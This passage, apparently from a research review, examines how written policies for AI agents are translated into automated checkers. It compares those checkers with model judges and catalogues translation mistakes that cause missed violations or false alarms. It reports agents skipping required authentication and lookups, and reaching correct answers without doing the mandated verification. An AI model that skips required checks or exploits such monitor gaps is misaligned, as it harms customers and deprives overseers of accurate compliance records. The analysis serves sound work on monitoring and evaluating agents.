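If the checker flags 14% of runs, the corrected violation rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.958 − 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.858 ≈ 4.7%. A company that reported 14% would overstate its agent's violations threefold. The correction also changes comparisons between agents. If the same checker flags 14% of one agent's runs and 12% of another's, the corrected rates are 4.7% and 2.3%, so the first agent breaks the policy about twice as often. This assumes that the checker has the same error rates on both agents.

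The weak point of this estimate is the false-alarm rate, *f*, because it comes from only eight false alarms in 80 runs, and a small error in it changes the estimate a lot when violations are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, flagging 14% of runs implies that about 10% are violations. If it is 14%, there may be no violations. Both false-alarm rates are within the confidence interval for *f*.

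The false-alarm rate also changes with the setting. On SafeAgentBench it was about 1%. VIGIL flagged 20% of the 216 runs with published skills. At its rates from the labelled test, about 25 of those alarms would have been real and 19 false. In fact, 34 were real and 10 were false, which puts the false-alarm rate nearer 5.5%, assuming VIGIL missed few violations.

A company that wants a reliable estimate of its violation rate would have to label some of its own runs. If the checker's false-alarm rate is around 10%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 860 compliant runs. A company that only wants to find violations can skip correcting the rate and have someone read the alarms.

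### A medical policy in Cedar

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar translator on the medical-records policy with 88 rules and had no labels to correct with. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of the rules, and the other 38 came from an automated hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues, who commissioned the policy, had hand-coded guardrails for 23 rules. They left out most of the other enforceable rules because these needed medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

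In the Cedar pipeline, Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules, and Cedar's software checks them and returns any errors to the model. Two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the meaning of the rules with the policy text. To make the comparison with the hand-coded version fairer, the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe restrictions that appear in Hong and colleagues' tool code but not in the written policy.

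They then replayed recorded runs and counted those in which the rules would have blocked at least one call. The agent had worked under three conditions: writing its own web requests, using eight ready-made tools, or using those tools with the 23 hand-coded rules in force. The adversarial tasks are designed to make the agent break the policy.

| Tasks | Condition | All runs blocked | Runs with an attempted write blocked |
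|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Own requests | 91 of 300 (30%) | 89 of 89 (100%) |
| Original | Tools | 173 of 300 (58%) | 79 of 84 (94%) |
| Original | Tools and hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 (56%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |
| Adversarial | Own requests | 36 of 50 (72%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Adversarial | Tools | 41 of 50 (82%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| Adversarial | Tools and hand-coded rules | 42 of 49 (86%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

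Mondl and colleagues conclude that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules do. Their best evidence comes from the condition in which the hand-coded rules were enforced. Those rules stopped every call that broke them, so any call that Cedar blocks in that condition must violate some other part of the policy. This holds only if the Cedar rules are no stricter than the policy and the replay left out calls that the hand-coded rules had already rejected. The replay may have included those calls, since the Cedar rules keep track of earlier failed writes.

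Rules that are too strict would produce the same numbers. None of the 300 original tasks was designed to provoke a violation, and the agent completed 67% of them with the hand-coded rules in force. Rules that block 85 of the 86 runs containing a write block nearly every attempt at that part of the job. The blocked runs could in principle be mostly among the 99 that failed anyway.

The rules also blocked many runs that changed nothing. With the eight tools, they blocked 173 of the original runs, of which 79 included a write and the other 94 only looked things up. These counts come from Mondl and colleagues' own tables and contradict their claim that runs without a write can't be blocked.

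The published Cedar code makes it clear that at least some rules are stricter than the policy:

- One rule rejects any order for a medical service whose priority isn't "stat", meaning immediate. It comes from the tool code. The policy says almost the opposite, that an order should be urgent only if the user asked for that, and a separate Cedar rule enforces this. A routine order that states its priority therefore can't pass, because "routine" breaks one rule and "stat" breaks the other. The "stat" rule fired 280 times.
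- The policy tells the agent to confirm whether a duplicate entry is intended. The rule forbids duplicates outright, since the recordings contain no such confirmations. It fired 89 times.
- The policy asks the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The rule blocks any request for more than 50 records, a limit that the researchers chose themselves. It fired 139 times.
- After a tool error, the policy tells the agent to stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps. The rule blocks the next call, even if it is a harmless lookup. It fired 346 times.

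A third of the rule firings (917 of 2,758) came from rules based on the tool code, so they aren't evidence that the rules cover the written policy.

The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, are harder to judge because the count doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. Before a write, both rules require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm in their latest message, as the policy asks. If the agents skipped this step, the blocks were correct, and the hand-coded rules may have missed a serious problem. If the users did confirm but the software that searches the messages failed to recognise it, the blocks were false alarms.

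There are no human labels to distinguish wider coverage from excessive strictness, and both are probably present to some extent. The study also does not count how many of the 88 rules it covers. A person could learn a lot by reading the 86 original runs that attempted a write under the hand-coded rules and marking which ones broke the policy.

### Compiling procedures into state machines

Zhang and colleagues could check each translation against an exact answer because software had generated the procedures. Each procedure is a project plan that has 5 to 18 steps, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order, and lists which steps depend on which others. A model reads the plan and builds a state machine from the steps, their prerequisites and a completion code for each step. Partway through, the client sends a message that cancels one step, changes what another depends on, and drops a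 prerequisite, and the model has to update the state machine to match.

| What the model had to extract | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dependencies, completion codes and the cancelled step | 99.5–100% |
| Changed dependencies | 81.2–98.4% |
| Dropped prerequisite, weakest result (Qwen3.6-35B) | 68.0% |

Reading the plan produced almost no errors, but updating it was much harder. An organisation that amends its manual by memo might have similar trouble, and would do better to retranslate the full revised text. These plans are also far easier than a manual, because they are built from 18 step templates and list the prerequisites explicitly.

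The accuracy figures describe the machine rather than its verdicts, but the experiment also shows how the machine's errors affect the agent's work. A machine that misses a dropped prerequisite is too strict and blocks a step that the client now allows. In the runs with the larger Qwen model and an active guard, the agent failed to carry out 68 steps it should have, and the machine had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked. Most machines were still good enough, and the guarded agent usually completed over 90% of projects without a mistake. Even the model with 68% accuracy on dropped prerequisites reached 97% to 99%, perhaps because a wrong prerequisite does no harm if the agent has already completed that step.

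Errors in reading the conversation did more damage. For every message, a model must decide which step the user is asking for, much as the shop's checker must decide whether a customer has confirmed. When the researchers had another model reword the requests, accuracy at this task fell only from 100% to about 97.6%. But a project has 44 turns, and one misread request can ruin it, so the share of projects that the guarded agent completed without a mistake fell from 100% to 78%.

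## Which translation mistakes recur, and how do they distort the verdict?

Most of the mistakes researchers have found in translated rules leave code that runs without errors but tests for slightly the wrong thing. The effect on the verdict usually depends on where the mistake is. A typical rule has a trigger (the agent cancels an order) and a requirement (a record has shown that order as pending). The checker raises false alarms if the trigger is too broad or the requirement too strict, and it misses violations if the trigger is too narrow or the requirement too lax.

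The table gives an example of each common mistake. The shop's trajectories A and D follow the rule, and B and C break it. In the first row, *ok* stands for whatever the calendar rule requires.

| Mistake | Policy | Wrong encoding | Right encoding | Run that shows the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | A restriction on bulk calendar changes | G( change → ok ) | G( change ∧ bulk → ok ) | The agent moves one meeting | False alarm |
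| Reversed if-then | Manual override allowed except in two conditions, *e* and *h* | G( *a* ∧ ¬*e* ∧ ¬*h* → X *p* ) | G( *p* → ¬*e* ∧ ¬*h* ) | Override stays available during *e* | Missed violation |
| Order reduced to a ban | Look up before cancelling | G ¬cancel | G ∀*o* ( cancel(*o*) → O pending(*o*) ) | A | False alarm |
| "Some" instead of "every" | Look up before cancelling | ∃*o* F( pending(*o*) ∧ F cancel(*o*) ) | G ∀*o* ( cancel(*o*) → O pending(*o*) ) | B and D | Missed violation on B, false alarm on D |
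| Lost order number | Look up and confirm before cancelling | G( cancel → O pending ∧ O confirmed ) | The same formula for each order *o* | C | Missed violation |
| Exact string | Deliver to the employee's address | The address must end in "UK" | Any form of the same address | The agent writes "United Kingdom" | False alarm |
| Name that never occurs | Look up before cancelling | Trigger is a call to `cancelOrder` | Trigger is a call to `cancel_order` | B and C | Missed violation |
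| Invented requirement | Run a mineral test | Run it at most once | No limit | The agent repeats the test | False alarm |
| Missing rule | Cancel only pending orders, with confirmation | G ∀*o* ( cancel(*o*) → O confirmed(*o*) ) | Add O pending(*o*) | The customer confirms and the agent cancels a shipped order | Missed violation |

### Lost qualifiers and reversed conditions

In the calendar example, the false alarm from VIGIL's labelled test, the translation dropped the word "bulk", so the check flagged a run in which the agent had harmlessly rescheduled a single event. Li and colleagues classify this as over-generalisation because the translated statement compiled correctly but covered too much.

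In this example the translator lost a word from the trigger, but losing one from the requirement has the opposite effect. If the translator drops "pending" from the shop's rule, any lookup satisfies the rule, and the program passes an agent that cancelled an order the record shows as delivered, provided the customer agreed.

A reversed condition is harder to see. It caused most of the failures on the manual-override requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa tested. The two exceptions in that requirement, EMCON and HERO, are conditions that restrict radio emissions. GPT 5-mini wrote this formula:

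> G( (*a* ∧ ¬*e* ∧ ¬*h*) → X *p* )

Here *a* means that automatic mode selection is active, *e* and *h* mean that EMCON and HERO are active, and *p* means that the override is permitted. An if-then statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. During EMCON, the "if" part is false, so the formula holds whether or not the override is permitted. The exception was meant to specify when the override must not be permitted, but the formula specifies only when it must be.

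The same reversal in the shop gives G ∀*o* ( confirmed(*o*) → F cancel(*o*) ), which requires a cancellation after every confirmation. B passes because a cancellation eventually follows the customer's confirmation. C fails, as it should, but only because the agent never cancelled W1. The formula does not detect the unwanted cancellation of W2, yet comparing only verdicts with labels would count C as a success for the checker. The formula also raises a false alarm when a customer confirms but then changes their mind, and the agent rightly leaves the order alone. NOMOS made a similar mistake with an operating policy when it compiled the telecom rule into a ban on payment requests for overdue bills.

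### Mistakes about order

A model that has trouble translating an ordering rule may turn it into a ban on one kind of event. VIGIL's model did this more often without its structured intermediate form, and Li and colleagues found the extra misses concentrated in rules about order, prerequisites and the state of the final product. In the shop example, a ban on every cancellation gives the right verdict on B, C and D and the wrong one on A, so it could score well on a test set with few proper cancellations. Bans work even less well for rules that require a later step. The telecom rule requiring a diagnostic after each repair doesn't forbid any call, so no ban on a single call can detect that the agent skipped the diagnostic.

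The "some instead of every" mistake appears in *MANTRA*, which generates compliance tests from manuals. Under one manual, a warehouse picker should collect hardware that is in stock, and the test requires an inventory check before the assignment. In the solver, this means there must be two steps *i* < *j*, with the inventory check at *i* and the assignment at *j*. A run that assigns a picker, checks the inventory and assigns a picker again meets this requirement, just as B satisfies the shop's version. *MANTRA* states that the requirement rules out runs in which the assignment comes before the check, but this is true only of runs like one assignment followed by one check, where no assignment comes after a check. The requirement also fails any run without an assignment, which is the same false alarm as on D.

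That second property can be correct for a single test. Each MANTRA test describes one situation, such as an employee who needs a monitor that is in stock, and an agent that never assigns a picker hasn't done the job. If another check allows only one assignment, "some assignment" and "every assignment" mean the same thing, so the encoding is correct. The property is wrong as a standing rule, because most conversations with a shop involve no cancellation. A company that applied such checks from a test suite to live traffic would flag every conversation in which a customer only asked a question.

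In MANTRA's language, `precedes` and `follows` require both calls to occur, while `before` and `after` apply only if the agent makes the call in question. A translator can still choose the wrong form or leave out the order entirely. For example, an early version of the monitor test required the check and the assignment but accepted them in either order.

The lost order number in C has a close parallel in the airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote in Datalog. Any change to a reservation needs the customer's confirmation, but that confirmation can come from anywhere earlier in the conversation and doesn't have to be about that reservation. Under this rule, agreeing to change one booking therefore also counts as agreeing to cancel another. The paper acknowledges this as a property of the policy. A separate rule could still block the cancellation.

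A translation can also get order wrong by accepting an out-of-date check. If a policy tells a coding agent to scan its code for security faults before publishing it, the formula G( push → O scan_passed ) requires only that a scan passed at some earlier point. It therefore accepts an agent that scans the code, changes it and then publishes. Palumbo and colleagues' version avoids this by requiring a passing scan after every recent edit.

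### Exact wording and names that never occur

MANTRA reports a manual review of all 297 tests that its automatic validation had accepted. Some checks unnecessarily required an argument to match an exact string. A check for the delivery address "123 Main St., London, UK" would have failed an agent that wrote "United Kingdom" instead of "UK". Other checks required exact wording for the reason for cancelling a flight, or expected "New York" where the booking tool takes an airport code such as "JFK". The researchers removed these strings by hand, but wanted to keep exact matching for identifiers such as user IDs, where a small difference matters.

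A manual for playing a doctor in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch* calls for giving a patient with diabetes insulin or a food high in glucose, "for example, Cookies", but the check for this rule accepted only cookies. The researchers widened it to accept any food high in glucose. As they describe it, the corrected check still requires food, so it would fail an agent that gave insulin.

When a prohibition depends on matching an exact string, the check misses violations instead. A travel test published with *MANTRA* forbids a second booking of the same trip, but only if the agent gives the reason as exactly "NorthBridge compliance workshop". An agent that books the trip twice and writes "compliance workshop" both times will pass.

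Looser matching can also produce wrong verdicts. Palumbo and colleagues' coding rule treats a scan as passed if the output contains the letters "PASS", so a failed scan that quotes the line `DB_PASSWORD = "abc"` would count as passed.

Some translated rules refer to a name that never appears in the record. Suppose the record labels the customer's messages "user" and the translated rule looks for "customer". No message can count as a confirmation, so every cancellation fails, including the one in A. If the rule instead looks for calls to `cancelOrder` when the tool is called `cancel_order`, it never applies, and B and C pass. The shop will probably discover the first mistake within a day. The second could go unnoticed for years, because a correct checker also reports no violations when the agent follows the policy.

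Another published MANTRA test forbids the agent to inspect a patient whose ID is empty, a rule that hardly any run will break.

Some rules have no good encoding in the available vocabulary. A cabin-safety manual says that the crew should not tell passengers about a bomb threat, and the agent has a tool that makes announcements from free text. Banning all announcements would flag routine ones, while banning the words "We have received a bomb threat" would miss any other wording. MANTRA concludes that no check could properly capture this rule. Its checks can only compare calls and arguments, but the rule depends on what an announcement means.

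### Invented and missing rules

A requirement invented in translation can be hard to spot because it is often sensible. Some of MANTRA's checks allowed only one call to a tool. That limit is reasonable for surgery, but the game manual sets no such limit on mineral tests, so the researchers deleted those checks. The Cedar translation of the medical-records policy turned "retrieve only what you need" into a limit of 50 records. Keeping the source text beside each rule helps reviewers catch these additions.

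When a translation omits a rule, reviewers have no check to examine. Two published telecom tests in *MANTRA* involve almost the same situation, in which a customer with a suspended line asks the agent to restore it. One requires the agent to look up the customer's bills first. The other requires it to restore the line and send no payment request, but doesn't require the lookup. Neither test checks the contract's end date, although the telecom policy forbids restoring a line whose contract has ended. How much the missing date check matters depends on the contracts in the test database.

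These omissions may have occurred because MANTRA gives the model only a few passages of the manual at a time. The passages printed with these two tests mention billing problems but not contracts. The problem with the diabetes check had a similar cause, since the list of foods high in glucose was in a passage the model hadn't received. When a rule is missing, the first thing to check is therefore which passages the model received.

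### Why mechanical checks catch few of these

Mechanical checks compare the generated code with the tool descriptions, not with the policy's prose, so they can't detect that "bulk" is missing. MANTRA's repair loop catches wrong tool names and wrong argument types. Checks like these would find `cancelOrder`, and they would find the wrong message label if the description lists the permitted ones. But they would miss a mix-up between "New York" and "JFK", because both are valid strings, and a reversed condition, because reversing it doesn't change the types. A solver can detect a rule that never fires or that contradicts another, but it would miss a ban on all cancellations, which can fire and contradicts no other rule.

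Newcomb and Ochoa's results give a rough idea of how many translation errors a program could detect. They recorded 137 errors in incorrect formulas. A program could detect the 2 syntax errors and the 12 cases in which a model defined a proposition but never used it. The other 123 errors, or 90%, would mostly require someone to compare the formula with the requirement.

### Translation error or unclear policy?

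In all the examples so far, the prose rules out the wrong encoding, or at least gives no support for it. Other disagreements start in the policy. The hardware manual used by *MANTRA* requires a signature on delivery "for all hardware over $2,000". One of the requests generated from it is for two monitors with a total value of $2,040. If the limit applies to the delivery, the agent must request a signature:

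> G ∀*o* ( deliver(*o*) ∧ total_value(*o*) > 2000 → signature(*o*) )

If the limit applies to each item, it need not, since the monitors presumably cost about $1,020 each:

> G ∀*o* ( deliver(*o*) ∧ highest_item_price(*o*) > 2000 → signature(*o*) )

An agent that delivers the monitors without a signature fails under the first formula and passes under the second. Both readings are defensible, and only the company can say which one it meant, so a translator that chooses either one hasn't made a mistake, but it should report that it had to choose.

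The same manual also has no procedure for ordering out-of-stock hardware with a lead time of exactly seven days, only one for shorter lead times and another for longer ones. A translator that copies both conditions leaves the agent with no permitted way to order such an item. One that replaces the second condition with "otherwise" is guessing that the procedure for longer lead times applies. Policies can also contradict themselves. Li and colleagues found a set of Cloudflare skills in which an example broke the skills' own rule about handling secrets.

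Palumbo and colleagues point out that when a generated rule doesn't match the policy, the cause may be either the translation or the policy itself. It can be difficult to tell which from the outside. MANTRA reports that the conflicts its system couldn't resolve came mainly from ambiguity in the manuals. This is only an impression, because the researchers didn't review those conflicts, and they also say that more rounds of automatic repair would have settled many of them. After five rounds, 406 of the 703 generated tests had not passed validation, so the share of ambiguous cases could be large or small.

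Translation errors can be fixed in the code, but the policy's owner has to decide what an ambiguous rule means. Until then, the fairest option is to report the verdict under each reading.

### How often each mistake occurs

Frequencies are scarce. Newcomb and Ochoa provide the only detailed count, and it covers software requirements, not operating policies:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
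| Wrongly formulated proposition | 29 |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is broken | 23 |
| Missing temporal operator | 18 |
| Proposition defined but never used | 12 |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 |
| Formula implies something the requirement does not | 7 |
| Misused operator | 6 |
| Wrong syntax | 2 |

Some formulas contained several errors, so the 137 errors come from about 114 wrong formulas. The categories also overlap. For example, a reversed condition can make a formula true when the requirement is broken. Some entries are mainly stylistic. A proposition such as "connection unsuccessful" is harmless unless the formula also uses "connection successful" and allows both to be true at once.

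These counts depend heavily on the choice of requirements. Two of the 15 requirements account for about 40% of the wrong formulas, with 25 from the manual override and 22 from the rule about who may talk during a call. The models also had to invent their own propositions, so a translator with a fixed list of tools and fields would probably make fewer errors of the second kind.

The other sources mostly give examples. Li and colleagues attribute VIGIL's eight false alarms to faulty translations, but don't say how many came from lost qualifiers and how many from the wrong kind of ordering rule. MANTRA's researchers discarded 12 of the 297 tests they read, some for being trivial, and corrected checks in others without counting the corrections. Sharma and colleagues found one lost condition in a sample of ten rules, which is too few to estimate a rate.

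Published examples of translation mistakes probably over-represent false alarms, because people investigate alarms and rarely look at runs that passed. Newcomb and Ochoa read every formula instead of waiting for a wrong verdict, and the error they recorded most often was leaving out part of the requirement. A checker with that error usually misses violations.

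## Is a generated checker better than asking a model to judge the run directly?

A tested checker is usually better for rules about tool calls, order numbers, amounts and the sequence of events, while a judge is better for rules that depend on what people meant. Many rules, including the shop's cancellation rule, need both. VIGIL's checker caught far more violations than a judge using the same model, but the study's labelled test kept only violations that researchers could tie to recorded events, which suits a checker.

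### What each method gets wrong

A generated checker is consistent, takes little compute to run and can be corrected, but if its code misreads the policy, it repeats that mistake on every run. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a guard built from logic rules, points out that deterministic results can still be wrong.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that a model judge changed its verdict between readings much less often than expected. Over 2,160 airline and retail runs from τ²-bench, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a run twice. Its mistakes were also consistent. Human annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent made a database change that the policy forbade, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, with or without the policy in its prompt. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of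 the correct runs.

A simple rule-based check also caught all 11, but the comparison isn't fair. The check used the benchmark's answer key to find out whether the task called for any change, and a company has no such key for live conversations.

Judges can also be far too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge flagged 159 of 207 cases (77%) under four policies, while two of the paper's authors found violations in only 42 (20%). The judge caught 38 of the 42 and raised 121 false alarms. A company therefore can't tell whether its judge is too strict or too lenient until someone labels some runs.

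Models also have trouble judging long runs. Alamdari and colleagues asked models whether artificial sequences of shapes and animals satisfied temporal rules. The models' accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew from 1 to 20. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports similar difficulty when a judge had to follow every action of a coding agent through a long log. A program doesn't have this problem, because it only has to store a few facts about each order.

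Rereading the run for each rule also costs money. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a judge had to read about 240,000 tokens to check one run against eight rules separately. The researchers then had a small model write a factual summary of each run once, and judged every rule from that summary. This took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, and on all eight sets of policies the same small model was at least as accurate as when it reread the run. The summaries sometimes left out evidence from long tool outputs and messages. For some rules about a single action, a plain list of events extracted by ordinary code worked better than the summary.

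The clearest result in favour of code comes from *OpenComputer* (2026), which compared programs and a model judge against hand-checked verdicts on 120 computer tasks. The programs agreed with the hand-checked verdicts on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed with them on 95. But these programs inspect the state of the software after the task, so the result doesn't show how well code translated from a written policy would do.

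### AgentPex: extracted rules, model judges

AgentPex, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, extracts rules as a translator would but leaves the verdict to judges. GPT-5 mini reads the agent's prompt and tool descriptions and lists the rules they state explicitly. It sorts them into four groups:

- what the agent may say, and how
- the order of steps
- forbidden sequences of tool calls
- permitted arguments

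It also predicts a plan and a final state from the customer's request. For the airline agent, the first two groups alone contained 68 and 36 rules. Seven judges, also running on GPT-5 mini, then compare the run with these lists and predictions, and each gives a score from 0 to 100. The overall score is

> *S* = min( lowest score from a critical judge, Σ *wᵢSᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ* )

where *Sᵢ* is a judge's score and *wᵢ* is its weight, from 1 to 3. Taking the minimum stops good marks on minor matters from hiding a serious failure.

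Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In this test, 48 of the 58 Claude runs that earned a perfect reward broke a procedural rule. Claude committed 723 violations across all its runs, and 449 of them were mild ones in which it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. Some violations by the other agents were more serious. For example, o4-mini skipped a required authentication in seven cases. All three agents are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

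In one of the perfect-reward runs, a customer asks the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings, and the agent cancels the right ones. AgentPex scores the run at 85, partly because the agent didn't look up the bookings again afterwards. That extra requirement came from the predicted plan. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lists 43 requirements in the airline policy, and a second lookup isn't among them. Checking again may be sensible, but skipping it doesn't break the policy.

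The evidence for AgentPex's accuracy is limited. People reviewed 13 violations that one of the judges had flagged in telecom runs and found no false alarms, but with a sample this small, as many as one flag in five could still be wrong. They reviewed only two evaluations that the judge had marked as compliant, which is too few to estimate how often it misses violations. For the extraction step, they checked ten rules and ten prompt passages. One rule had lost its condition, and the extraction had missed one passage, about JSON formatting. Sharma and colleagues had the judges score each run only once, so the study doesn't show how much the scores would vary if repeated.

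Auditing each run took about nine model calls, 139 seconds and $0.019. At that price, 10,000 audits cost $190, so cost alone is a weak argument against judges as small as GPT-5 mini.

The categories can also lead judges to penalize one mistake more than once. The ban on writing and calling a tool in the same message is a rule about the order of steps, but the model can also list it as a rule about what the agent says, so two judges deduct points for the same violation. Similarly, one invented tool argument can lower the scores for arguments, plan and final state. Sharma and colleagues suggest merging duplicate rules and tracing related violations to one cause.

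A few lines of code could have found those 449 violations of this rule without a judge, since the record shows whether a message contains both text and a tool call.

### PolicyGuard against ToolGuard

Before each tool call that would change data, PolicyGuard has a model read the policy, a generated checklist for that tool and the whole conversation. The model then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with Python guards from ToolGuard, the IBM pipeline, on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. Three agents attempted each task four times, and PolicyGuard used the same model as the agent it checked.

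| Agent | Violations caught, ToolGuard | Violations caught, PolicyGuard | Calls blocked, ToolGuard | Calls blocked, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 14 | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 79% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 16 | 18 of 19 | 71% | 58% |
| All three | 19 of 34 | 35 of 37 | 75% | 47% |

Over all three agents, PolicyGuard's block rate is closer to two thirds of ToolGuard's than to half. The paper's description of it as roughly half is true for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The counts of violations are small, and nobody labelled the individual calls. Any attempted change counts as a violation in a task where the agent should refuse. In the other tasks, a block may still be correct, for example if the agent hasn't yet asked for confirmation.

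Task success is better evidence. PolicyGuard raised the share of tasks solved in all four attempts from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ToolGuard raised the share to 52% for GPT-5.4 but lowered it to 58% for Claude and 44% for Gemini, because ToolGuard blocked too many legitimate changes.

The conversation matters because the same booking call can be right or wrong, depending on whether the customer has agreed to the flights, passengers and payment method. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 airline requirements as depending on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. They also tested a judge without the checklist. In 104 runs of tasks that required a change, the agent succeeded 26% of the time when this judge had the conversation and never when it didn't.

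Much of PolicyGuard's advantage may therefore come from the information it can read. The ToolGuard code in this test could query the database but had no access to the conversation, even though ToolGuard's original design lets guards use the chat history. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a follow-up, also describes ToolGuard that way. The comparison doesn't show how generated code would perform with the same information as PolicyGuard. A checker for finished runs can use the whole conversation, but it still needs some way to interpret free text.

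The judge made mistakes with free text as well. It rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer hadn't answered with exactly "yes". In another run, it accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference, but the booking system then declined the payment because the card's balance was too low. Code that looked up the balance would have caught the error.

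PolicyGuard added about one or two cents and 13 to 45 seconds to an average run. Even so, runs with Claude and Gemini cost more under ToolGuard than under PolicyGuard, probably because blocked agents kept retrying. A checker that only examines finished runs wouldn't cause this expense.

### Near-Miss: replaying guards on finished runs

A customer asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking date, which the airline's 24-hour rule depends on. If the customer is telling the truth, the database ends up correct. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call this a near miss and use ToolGuard's code to find such cases.

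To make the guards work on finished runs, Near-Miss replaces their database queries with a search of the record:

1. It finds each tool call that changed data.
2. It runs the guard for that tool with the recorded arguments.
3. When the guard asks for a fact, it searches the earlier tool results for that fact.
4. If no earlier result contains the fact, it reports a near miss.

The researchers tried both generated code and a model for the search in step 3, which allows an unusually direct comparison. One researcher labelled about 400 runs by two agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5. Each cell below gives the results for Claude first, then Kimi.

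| Search method | Reported near misses that were real | Real near misses found |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 41%, 35% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex reading the run | 100%, 100% | 71%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading the run | 78%, 74% | 78%, 100% |

The best and worst results both came from generated code. GPT-5.1-Codex's code often failed to find lookups that the agent had made, so it raised many false alarms. But a company can test several programs on labelled runs, keep the best and fix its remaining faults, whereas it can't repair a model that judges runs directly in the same way. The perfect scores may be partly due to luck, since only about 7% of the labelled runs contained a near miss.

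With the best code, Rabinovich and colleagues found near misses in 8% to 17% of the runs in which an agent changed data. The agents most often skipped checking the flight's status, which they could do with a tool the researchers had added to the benchmark. Newer agents still skip required lookups. Kang and colleagues, who counted changes instead of runs, found that on tasks requiring a lookup, GPT-5.4 made 34% of its changes without doing the lookup first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 15%.

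Even a crude program can expose skipped work. Schabert and Peters compared the names of the tools an agent called with those its procedure required. On a procedure for verifying business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that used none of the required verification tools. The program does not check the sequence of calls or their arguments, so it would pass trajectory C, where the shop's agent cancels the wrong order.

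### GroundEval: checking the evidence behind an answer

Flynt (2026) presents *GroundEval*, which does a similar job for agents that answer questions from company records, as a replacement for model judges. Software observes a run and drafts a list of requirements, such as which places the agent must search and which documents it may read. A person corrects the draft, and from then on code scores both the answer and the search behind it.

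In Flynt's main example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that an employee had created no wiki page on a given day. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. Two judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the answer at 0.9 and 0.85, while GroundEval gave the answer 0 and the search 0.273. The judges saw only the question and the answer, so they couldn't audit the search, and the example doesn't show how a judge with the full record would have done.

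GroundEval's scores also need checking. Its formula multiplies the combined score by (1 − *v*)², where *v* is the share of tool calls that broke an access rule. In another of Flynt's examples, the agent read documents it had no right to use and committed seven violations. Flynt reports a score of 0.230 after the penalty, but the formula gives 0.230 with no penalty (0.6 × 0.384).

The drafts also depend on the runs they come from. If the observed agent never needed a certain check, the draft won't include it, and the reviewer has to notice the gap.

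### Dividing a rule between code and a judge

For the shop's rule, code can read the order numbers and statuses and keep track of the sequence, while a model decides whether a message confirms a cancellation. AgentLTL has a place for such a model, because one of the custom predicates that Elkoussy and Perez allow could call a judge. Here is how the work would divide on the four trajectories:

| Trajectory | What code can establish | Question left for the judge |
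|---|---|---|
| A | The record showed W1 as pending before the cancellation | Does the customer's "yes" agree to cancelling W1? |
| B | Nothing came before the first cancellation, so the run fails | None |
| C | No record showed W2 as pending, so the run fails | None |
| D | The agent cancelled nothing, so the run passes | None |

The judge answers one question about one exchange instead of reading four whole runs. The verdicts on B, C and D are deterministic. The verdict on A becomes repeatable once the shop saves the judge's answer. A wrong answer would still produce a wrong verdict, but a reviewer can see which answer the verdict depended on.

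The in-car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* runs 25 checks in code alongside a model that criticises the agent's draft. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a graph of steps. A model judges whether the conversation satisfies each step, while code stores the agent's position in the graph and rejects steps that don't exist. PolicyGuide raised the share of telecom tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all four attempts from 19% to 61%, compared with 20% with PolicyGuard. On a subset of 40 tasks, the share was 68% with the graph and 35% when the model had only the policy text. Translating a policy into a graph can therefore help even when a model still decides whether each step has happened.

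A judge can also reveal rules that a checker lacks. When Yu and colleagues had a judge compare runs with the full policy, it flagged 14 changes that their handwritten checker had passed. These fell under clauses missing from the checker, such as the one against changing a flight's origin or destination. A company could look for such gaps by running a judge on a sample of the runs that its checker passed and having a person review what the judge flags.

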